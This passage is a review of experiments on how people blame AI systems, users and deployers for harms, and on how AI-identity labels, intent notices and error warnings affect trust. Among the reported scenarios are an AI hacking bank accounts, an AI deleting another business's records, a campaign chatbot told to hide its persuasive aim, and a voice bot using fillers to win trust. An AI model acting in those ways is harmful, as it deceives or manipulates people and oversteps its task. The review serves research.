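Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, seem to have found the opposite of what the service experiments showed. Fifty people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

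In further experiments, the researchers varied who chose the crime and who carried it out. They also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Each party had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| What happened | Blame on the AI | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
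| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

The AI got more blame than its user only when it had chosen the crime itself, and a human in the AI's place got even more. A human who decided to hack received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. For only asking for money, the scores were 50 for a human and 26 for an AI. Humans also got more blame than AIs for giving the order and for obeying it. Service experiments, which compare a bot with a human in the same job, likewise find that the human gets more blame.

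The gap was widest for obeying an order, where the human scored 87 and the AI 47. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains this. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so obeying suggests that the person shares the intention. People may see an AI as a tool when it follows the same order. However, more autonomy did not always bring more blame. An AI that chose its own goal scored about the same as one that chose only the means.

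If Alex is a bot, it resembles the AI that chose the means, because nobody told it to promise cash refunds on sale boots. But the basic hacking story offered only the AI and its user to blame, not the company behind the AI.

Carro and Lagnado later added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they held the user less responsible than before, although in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. The user's blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story kept the user's actions the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. People apparently divide blame to some extent even when the rating scales don't require it.

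Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can be held more responsible for a team's mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is another person. In four studies, 1,801 participants considered stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The second member was either an AI system or another employee, and the stories did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

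Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of blame, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI. For a simple filing error, for example, they gave an employee 65 points when the teammate was an AI and 54 when it was a colleague. Even when participants imagined being that employee, they blamed themselves more if they worked with an AI (48 to 59 points) than with a person (41 to 48).

These averages may hide the kind of disagreement seen in the "Dr. A.I." ratings. If 30% of people gave the human all of the responsibility because they refused to blame software, and the rest split it evenly, the human would get 65 points on average. Answers did vary more when the teammate was an AI. In the case about falsified financial information, the standard deviation was about 23 points, compared with 11 for all-human teams.

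Nyilasy and colleagues also attribute their result to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and in the second study this accounted statistically for 5 of the 12 extra points. Whether they thought the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have been justifying their earlier answer. The researchers also did not preregister the studies. Carro and Lagnado provide better evidence about autonomy, because they changed who made the decision and then measured the blame.

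The slider explains part of the difference from the service experiments. It had a human at one end and the AI or second employee at the other, with no place for the bank or the software supplier, so any responsibility people didn't assign to the AI had to go to the human teammate. When customers can blame the firm instead, they often do. An employee who approves AI-drafted replies could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone this way if the shop names her when a customer complains.

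### Messages that an AI may have written

An AI can also take blame away from a person. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, tested this with students who chatted through either WhatsApp or Google Allo. Allo used AI to suggest short replies, which users could send with a tap. Students using Allo could not see whether their partner had typed a message or tapped a suggestion.

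Each student tried to agree with a partner on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers, followed a script, and refused to agree in half the conversations. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

After failed conversations on WhatsApp, students gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility and themselves 16.5%. On Allo, they gave their partner 64%, themselves 20% and the AI 16%. A few students who blamed the AI heavily raised its average, which was 7.5% without the extreme answers. But the AI wrote none of the partner's messages, because the partner never used its suggestions. The mere possibility that it was involved may have partly excused the partner.

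A weakness of the experiment is that only the Allo group could choose "AI" as an answer, and people may assign some share to any option they are given. After successful conversations, however, the AI's share was only about 1.5%, so offering the option did not add much by itself. The groups whose conversations failed were also small, with 24 students each. The result is a reason to take the effect seriously, but it does not establish the effect's size.

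An AI label can also change what people infer about a sender from a message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 399 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. When residents criticised the event, John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but only some were labelled as written with AI help.

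In the smaller study, participants rated how likely a warm person would be to write the message and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of both ratings. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no information about the sender's warmth, and a higher score means it suggests that the sender is warm.

| Message | Score without a label | Score with an AI label |
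|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With the label, the apology no longer made John seem warm and the accusation no longer made him seem cold, though only the change for the apology was statistically significant on its own. The pattern was similar in the larger study. On a seven-point scale, the label lowered John's perceived warmth from 5.8 to 4.8 after an apology, but made no significant difference after an accusation (4.1 without the label and 4.2 with it). So there is good evidence that an AI label weakens an apology, but only a hint that it softens an accusation. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, people mostly said that he needed help finding the words, and few thought that he didn't care.

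An apology from Alex would carry less weight with the customer if the shop labelled it as AI-written. The effect of an unlabelled apology is less clear if she thinks there is a 60% chance that Alex is a bot. If she weighted the human score of 0.75 and the AI score of 0.50 by those odds, the apology would score 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60. If she treated Alex as human until told otherwise, as Dvorak and colleagues' players did with their unknown partners, it would score 0.75. Khadpe and colleagues did not test suspicion alone, and their label described a friend who had some help rather than a bot.

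Suspicion can also lead people to punish someone who did nothing wrong. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid workers a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in five grids. Some workers could press a button to see an AI's answer. Another 491 people in the UK then received 40p each, and every penny they chose to spend cut the workers' bonuses by 5p. All the workers they judged had counted correctly, and those who used the AI had broken no rule and harmed nobody.

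The more a worker had relied on the AI, the more people punished them. On average, people destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the AI for all five grids, compared with 10% for workers who had no access to it. The median for workers who had used it for all five was 20%, so a minority who punished harshly pulled up the average.

Other workers reported their own use, which the people judging them could not check. Workers who said they had never used the AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for workers whom the researchers had observed not using it. The difference was statistically significant but less than 2p, whereas known heavy use cost a worker about 26p more than having no access to the AI. Suspicion therefore reduced bonuses much less than proof did. It may have even less effect in ordinary life, because each person in the experiment judged thirteen cases side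 by side, including several workers who admitted using the AI.

### Where an AI's share of the blame goes

Someone who blames an AI cannot collect money from it, and a court has to leave the AI out when it divides fault among the parties to a case. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with the AI's share of the blame in an experiment with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it.

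- Fake kidnapping: A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares recordings in which she begs for rescue. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- Weight-loss plan: A man with a kidney condition follows a diet from an AI and a fasting schedule from a friend. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor first, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- Leaked manuscript: An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
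- Data loss: A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records, which are on the same server.

The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal definition of fault. A party was at fault if it had failed to take reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. The participants' answers are therefore closer to judgments of legal liability than of moral blame.

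In the experiment's first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned some legal rules about compensation and divided it again, while a calculator showed what each answer would mean in dollars.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of answers) and the data loss (37%), where the deployer's product had helped to cause the harm, and less often for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%), where it had not. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the records without asking and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another pointed out that the AI could delete files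 only if the deployer allowed it to. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used in daily life were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

The second phase tested for blame leakage, in which the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The researchers measured it against two standards. Under the absolute standard, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. Under the proportional standard, everyone's share should grow by the same factor, which is how American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay.

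Three participants gave the same first answer for the leaked manuscript: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35% and AI 15%. Each then dealt with the AI's share differently. The dollar amounts in the table assume comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. The last column also assumes that each defendant owes only its own share and that the user has no money.

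| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Most the victim can recover | Recovered if the user cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Blame leaks to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

When the AI was removed from the list, the participant in the last row added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's. The AI's share accounted for only 15 of those 25 points. The other 10 came from the deployer, whose share fell from 40% to 30%. The victim could therefore recover $15,000 less than if the deployer had taken over the AI's share, or $25,000 less if the user could not pay.

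By the absolute standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI (73%). It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and at least some of it went to the victim in 13 of those.

The 73% and 27% figures differ mostly because they rest on different views of how much blame the deployer should take. Someone who raises every share in proportion, as in the middle row of the table, has not singled out the victim, and counts as leaking blame only if the deployer should have taken all of the AI's share. The 27% is better evidence that people actively move blame onto victims and users. The 73% is more useful to anyone who already believes that deployers should answer for their systems, because it measures how often jurors would not hold them fully responsible. Either figure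 may partly reflect people changing their minds, since no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

In the boots example, the customer is both the victim and the user who typed the question, so blame that shifted to either would fall on her. But she did much less to cause her loss than some of the victims in these cases, so the percentages do not apply to her.

Participants were often hard on victims who could have protected themselves. In the weight-loss case, they gave the victim an average of 64% of the fault in the second phase. He knew that the diet came from an AI, and he had ignored its written warning. This does not show that the warning raised his share, since he also knew about his kidneys and the harm came from his friend's advice to fast. Still, people could easily apply the same reasoning to a notice that says "You are chatting with an AI. Please check important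 information." On Malle and colleagues' model, such a notice makes it easier to conclude that the customer could and should have prevented the harm.

The husband in the fake kidnapping had no such warning. The researchers wrote the case to suggest a 20% share of the blame for the victims, because he could have called his wife before he paid, and the average share that participants gave them was close to that. He did not know that the voice was artificial, but the participants knew from the start. Their answers show how people judge someone fooled by an AI voice, which may differ from how that person would judge himself or the caller.

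### Whether legal rules change the findings

Jurors might adjust their findings once they know the legal consequences. Many American rules set a threshold of fault, so a single percentage point can decide who pays. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim with 1% of the fault gets nothing. A sympathetic juror could avoid this by deciding that the victim had no fault.

In the third phase, a third of participants learned only rules without such a threshold. The others learned one of the four rules in the table. The researchers then compared how often each group's findings fell on the side of the threshold that favours the victim.

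| Rule | Effect of the rule | Change in favour of the victim | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| 50% bar | A victim with at least half the fault gets nothing | +4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can claim everything owed from any defendant at fault | +0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
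| Joint and several liability from 51% | The victim can do so only from a defendant with most of the fault | +6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |

None of the four effects was significant on its own. Together, they came to a small but significant shift of 3.9 points towards the victim. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold after participants had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not.

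Some of those few answers look suspicious. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the figure at which the deployer could have to pay for everyone, after assuming something the case had not mentioned. None of the participants who explained such a change mentioned the money.

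Jurors in real cases may respond more strongly. The researchers reminded participants of their previous answers, which probably encouraged them to stay consistent, and the parties were imaginary. All the participants had a university degree and decided alone. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an analysis of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half of the fault in states where those victims would then receive no compensation. Other differences between the states could explain this result.

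Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting many jurors to invent fault. Under that rule, the author in the worked example could claim $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000, even if the editor had no money. But the rule would not restore the $15,000 that the author lost when blame shifted to him, and it would not help in the 23 answers that shifted blame only to the victim.

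### When people do not know what they dealt with

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told participants whether the counterpart was a human or an AI, so the results show how people assign blame when they know, or think they know, which one they are dealing with. Hohenstein and Jung's students were unsure who had written each message, but they knew that their partner was a person.

*People Dislike Chatbots, But Forgive Them More Often When Something Goes Wrong* (Gaetano, 2021) describes two experiments at the University of Göttingen that came closer to an ordinary support chat. In each, 200 participants contacted an energy company by online chat to change their address. They all dealt with a chatbot, but the researchers told only half of them that it was one. When something went wrong, the participants who knew it was a chatbot were more forgiving.

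This need not conflict with the finding that customers blame a company more when its bot fails, because people can excuse a bot and still be angry with the company that chose to use it. The results for participants who had not been told are harder to interpret, because some may have taken the chatbot for a person, some may have recognised it, and others may have been unsure. The comparison therefore measures the effect of telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, not the effect of being unsure whether they are.

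Without experiments that separate these groups, we don't know how doubt affects blame. An unsure customer might divide her blame according to the odds that Alex is a human or a bot. She might treat Alex as a careless employee until she learns otherwise, which would suit a shop that keeps its bot's identity vague. Or she might give Alex the benefit of the doubt, as the students in Hohenstein and Jung's study seem to have done for their partners. She might also resent the shop for leaving her to guess.

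It is also unknown whether an AI label makes people blame the customer more for failing to check. To test this, researchers would need to present the same broken promise with a human label, an AI label and no label, and let participants divide the blame among Alex, the shop, the developer and the customer. If the customer's share were higher with the AI label, disclosure would be shifting some of the blame onto the customer, whom it was meant to protect.

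The lack of such experiments may matter less for blame than for trust, because the mistake itself is evidence of what Alex is. At the original error rates of 15% for bots and 5% for humans, once the customer discovers that the answer was wrong, the chance that Alex is a bot rises from 60% to

(0.6 × 0.15) ÷ (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.82

She was unsure whether Alex was a human or an AI when she decided to trust Alex, but she can be fairly confident by the time she looks for someone to blame. If she reasons this way, experiments that tell participants which one they are dealing with are a reasonable guide to her reaction, and she will mostly blame the shop, even if Alex is a human employee who never looked up the policy.

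## Experiments on telling people they face an AI

By the time the refund fails to arrive, the customer can make a good guess about whether Alex was a human or an AI. With a notice at the top of the chat, she would have known while she could still act on it. But companies and researchers use "disclosure" for several different statements, and people respond to them differently.

| Notice | Example in the boots chat | What it could help her judge |
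|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "You are chatting with an AI" | Whether Alex is a person, and so roughly how often Alex is wrong |
| Error warning | "This assistant can make mistakes" | Whether to check an answer |
| Intent notice | "This assistant has instructions to offer store credit before refunds" | Whose interests an answer serves |
| Admission of AI use | "I drafted this reply with AI", signed by an employee | How much of the employee's own knowledge went into the reply |

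Real notices often combine two of these, as in "You are chatting with an AI. Please check important information."

Most experiments measure whether people trust, buy or agree less after a notice that they are dealing with an AI. A fall in trust is an improvement only if trust was too high. To improve calibration, a notice has to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones, and few researchers have tested whether notices do this.

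### Phone calls from a bot

The best-known field trial, now mainly of historical interest, is reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human, both following a tightly structured pitch. Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, describes the offer as the renewal of a loan that the customer had almost repaid, on special terms that lasted 24 hours. The human callers came from the best and the worst fifth of the company's sales staff. The chatbot's voice was so good that 97% of customers did not notice it was a machine.

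The chatbot sold as much as the best staff and four times as much as the weakest when it did not disclose its identity. Purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine.

According to Leeuwis, more than 56% of customers hung up after the announcement. If it was 56%, the 44% who stayed on the line made all the purchases, and they bought about half as often as customers who had heard no announcement (0.20 ÷ 0.44 = 0.45). Luo and colleagues found that these customers were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot was equally competent with and without the announcement.

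Some customers learned later in the call that they were talking to an AI, which weakened the effect. Accounts differ on how late the disclosure had to be. Document Media reported no harm to sales when it followed the conversation, but according to Leeuwis's summary, this worked less well than waiting until the customer had decided. Waiting is an attractive way for the company to be honest, but a customer who has already decided can use the information only to complain or cancel.

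It is hard to say whether the early announcement improved anyone's calibration. Customers were wrong to think the bot knew less, but they may have been right to turn down the loan. Luo and colleagues counted sales without separating borrowers who needed the money from those who gave in to a 24-hour deadline. The trial also provides little evidence about doubt, because it compares customers who knew they were dealing with a bot with customers who were almost all confident it was a person.

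Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a more routine kind of call. YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, uses a voice bot to phone drivers and ask whether they would carry a load between two cities. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. In the standard version, the bot introduced itself only as the company's dispatcher. In the disclosed version, it first said it was the company's "AI customer service". Other versions made it sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "super" or fillers such as "that, uh".

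The table shows percentage-point changes from the standard call, taken from Xu and colleagues' online appendix. In the standard call, roughly 85% of drivers responded and 35% showed interest in the load.

| Added to the standard call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
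| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

When the bot disclosed that it was an AI, fewer drivers responded, but about as many were interested in the load. Out of every 100 drivers, about 74 responded and 36 were interested, compared with 85 and 35 for the standard call. It seems that most of the drivers who dropped out would have refused the load anyway. Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure harms the platform's performance, which is true of the number of conversations. A rough 95% interval for the change in interest runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 4, so disclosure may have lost the platform a few willing drivers, but not as many as the 11-point fall in responses would suggest.

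The effect looks fairly harmless. Drivers who did not want to talk to a machine saved half a minute, and the others went on much as before. But interest is only a first step, since a human dispatcher settled the price later. The trial does not show whether drivers who knew about the bot ended up with better or worse jobs.

The effect of the fillers is more troubling. Adding fillers such as "uh" raised drivers' interest in a load by almost 20 points, though they have no bearing on whether the load is worth carrying. It also made drivers about 11 points more likely to share information with the bot, such as where their truck was. Xu and colleagues attribute this to greater trust. The hesitations may also have made the calls easier to follow, which would be less troubling. But if trust is the right explanation, drivers trusted the bot more even though it was no more reliable.

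Humanlike speech also roughly halved the drop in responses caused by disclosure, from 11.1 points to 5.5 for bots that used both fillers and interjections. A company can therefore tell people that they are talking to an AI and then win back some of their trust with humanlike sounds.

Telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot may suit a company better when the chatbot is likely to fail. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2021) reports the Göttingen experiments. When the chatbot could not solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more forgiving and more likely to stay with the company. But when the service mattered a great deal to customers, disclosure reduced their trust, which made them less loyal.

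Mozafari and colleagues attribute that loss of trust to prejudice against machines, but a sensible customer could behave the same way. In the boots example, she should check an answer she knows came from a bot when an error would cost her 15, but not when it would cost 10, because a check costs 2 and the expected loss in the second case is only 1.50. Greater caution over important tasks would be good calibration if the bot does make more mistakes than the staff.

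### Chatbots that argue for a policy

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity disclosure with an intent notice. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, then exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. Everyone learned that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

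About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. The rest saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not adapt its replies.

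Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference below 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger one. The label also didn't make people like the chatbot less or find it more manipulative. Of the people shown the label, 98% remembered it afterwards.

However, 98% to 99% of participants in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label even remembered seeing one. Since almost everyone could tell they were talking to an AI without the label, it was unlikely to change their minds. The result is good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot has little effect. It doesn't show how a label affects people who are unsure what they are dealing with, because the experiment included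 almost none.

The intent notice did give people new information, and it cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People who saw the chatbot's instructions thought of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though no angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice (3.4 against 3.0), so they had not lost interest. Because the notice revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, it is impossible to tell which of them people reacted to.

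Someone who learns that she is hearing one side of a case has good reason to discount it, but half may not have been the right discount. Changing one's mind because of an accurate, relevant fact is not a mistake, and a notice that prevents it leaves people worse informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved but did not test whether people resisted the chatbot's weak arguments more than its strong ones, so we know that the notice made people warier but not whether it made them better judges.

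Seeing the chatbot's instructions also changed whom people held responsible. They thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. A deployer therefore has more to fear from a rule that makes it disclose what its chatbot is instructed to do than from one that only requires an AI label.

Participants were more often unsure whether a human or an AI had written the text in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a short argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Those who saw no label were divided between "human", "AI" and "unsure", so a label would have told many of them something new. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 of a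 point compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to +2.0). Readers also judged the AI-labelled messages no less accurate and were no less willing to share them.

So people's prior knowledge cannot be the only reason identity labels fail to reduce persuasion. The labels attributed the messages to an "expert" AI or a human "policy expert", which may have made the AI seem more credible. Because the messages were written arguments, readers may also have judged the content separately from the author. Among older readers, though, support was about 3 points lower under the AI label than under the human one.

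Readers were probably reasonable to ignore the label in this case, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages before showing them.

### Admitting to AI use or being caught

When a person admits to having used AI, others still know whom they are dealing with but may think less of that person. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and others. People consistently trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to people feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the job.

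According to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it. It fell just as consistently when disclosure was compulsory, but less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust. About two thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures.

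Disclosing AI use makes people trust a writer less, even though they want it disclosed. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, then told them that JT had written it alone, had used AI to help or had left the writing entirely to AI. Participants considered JT less trustworthy, and were less willing to rely on the message, if AI was involved. They also said it was important for people to disclose their use of AI.

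Admitting to using AI does give people some useful information. If an employee says that AI drafted her reply about refunds, the customer has reason to wonder whether she knows the policy herself. But Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the customer will trust her less than a colleague who also used AI and didn't say so, even though she has given better evidence of honesty.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people admitted it themselves. This gives people a reason to be open only if they are likely to be caught. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as an admission, someone who cared only about being trusted would do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. The chance will often be that low, because readers are poor at recognising AI writing.

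Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compared what happens when an organisation discloses its use of AI with what happens when someone else reveals it. They showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and strep throat. Some participants saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated or edited the posts. Others saw a badge denying this, or no statement. A final group read all four posts without any statement, then read a supposed news report that the CDC had used AI and decided not to say so.

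Up-front disclosure lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 on a seven-point scale but did little damage to trust in the CDC. Learning about the AI use later, from a news report, left the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than up-front disclosure did. The report also accused the CDC of concealment, so the difference reflects reactions to both the AI use and the alleged concealment.

People who saw an up-front disclosure also answered fewer questions about the posts correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as learning 17% less, which makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the 17% appears to be the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Since participants got about 79% of the questions right, the loss comes to roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. The badge probably didn't distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying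 the use of AI learned as much as those who saw no badge.

All the posts were genuine CDC material, written by people as far as the researchers knew. Readers who believed them less or paid them less attention because of the label therefore became less well calibrated. The reaction to late discovery is easier to defend, because an organisation that hides how it produces its health advice may be hiding other things too.

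### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

An error warning is the only one of these notices that directly addresses reliability. Whether it works depends on how people respond to it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) divide that response into scepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). A customer may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error.

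Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or believed it but did nothing.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. In another study, information about the reliability of sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read, so their trust fell without becoming better calibrated.

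More specific help looks more promising. In three kinds of task, people who were told where an AI system tends to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. But explanations from the AI increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for targeted warnings is still limited, and that no study has compared risky and safe subjects within one experiment.

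The boots example shows why a specific warning could be worth so much more. Suppose the bot's 15% error rate is an average. A quarter of customers ask about sale items, and the bot gets 45% of those questions wrong. The rest ask about other things, and it gets 5% of those wrong. As before, an error costs 15 and a check costs 2.

| What the shop says about the bot | What the customer checks | Average cost per bot chat |
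|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No answers | 2.25 |
| "You are chatting with an AI" | Every answer | 2.00 |
| "This AI often gets sale items wrong" | Answers about sale items | 1.06 |

The specific warning saves her far more than the AI label does, and she makes only a quarter as many checks. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes would add nothing to the label if she already knew that bots are wrong 15% of the time. However, the shop would have to find out where its bot fails before it could give the specific warning, and it might then do better to fix the bot.

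The data from a small experiment on the placement of warnings cannot support Todkar's (2026) conclusion, in *The Transparency Trap*, that warnings can make people overconfident. Todkar asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI, which gave 378 sets of ratings. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Trust was high overall, at 3.9 out of 5, and placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar drew the conclusion from comments such as one participant's remark that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

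This idea is plausible but not established. Participants rated the influence of the disclaimer at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so it is unclear what the question measured. High trust across all the paragraphs does not show that disclaimers failed to reduce it. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs also described them as "general information about AI systems", which does not clearly warn readers that an AI wrote them. Most participants were men, and many had a master's degree. With fewer than 100 ratings for each placement, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

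People calibrate their trust better when they find out how often the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students in a pilot did no better than chance on them. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They knew throughout that it was an AI.

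When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn over five conversations to distrust a consistently wrong assistant. It still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than one that was always right (38%). Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

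In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. Telling people they face an AI could therefore make them check its advice less when they think machines are good at the subject. The customer might think machines are good at explaining a returns policy, and so check less when she learns that Alex is a bot.

Few people get feedback as quickly as these participants did. The customer learns that Alex was wrong when the money doesn't arrive on Friday, and by then she has already spent it. If she never contacts the shop again, she has no chance to use what she learned. The shop can learn from the bot's mistakes much more easily than she can, because it can compare thousands of chats with its own policy.

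### Leaving the conversation and changing one's mind

Identity disclosure had a clear effect in the phone trials and almost none in the experiments on political persuasion. One likely reason is that people could hang up on a caller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of chat before continuing, and note that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. Disclosure seems to affect whether people engage more than whether a good argument persuades them once they do. The truck drivers fit this pattern best, since disclosure reduced the number who responded but not the number who were interested.

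Differences in engagement do not explain all the results, however. In Luo and colleagues' trial, customers who were told they were talking to an AI bought less even if they stayed on the line. The chatbot that argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories changed minds less when it was labelled an AI than when it was labelled a human. Dvorak and colleagues' players sent fewer points to a known AI although they could not leave the game. Whether the counterpart is a human or an AI may matter more when people must rely on its word or goodwill, as in the loan calls and the trust game, but this does not explain the COVID-19 result.

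The phone calls and the political chats also differed in what people believed beforehand. Most of Luo and colleagues' customers would have taken the bot for a human, while almost all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised the chatbot. A better test would use a chatbot that people could not identify as AI, let them leave at any time, and have it make both true and false claims. Researchers could then see whether a notice drives people away, makes them doubt all the chatbot's claims or helps them reject the false ones.

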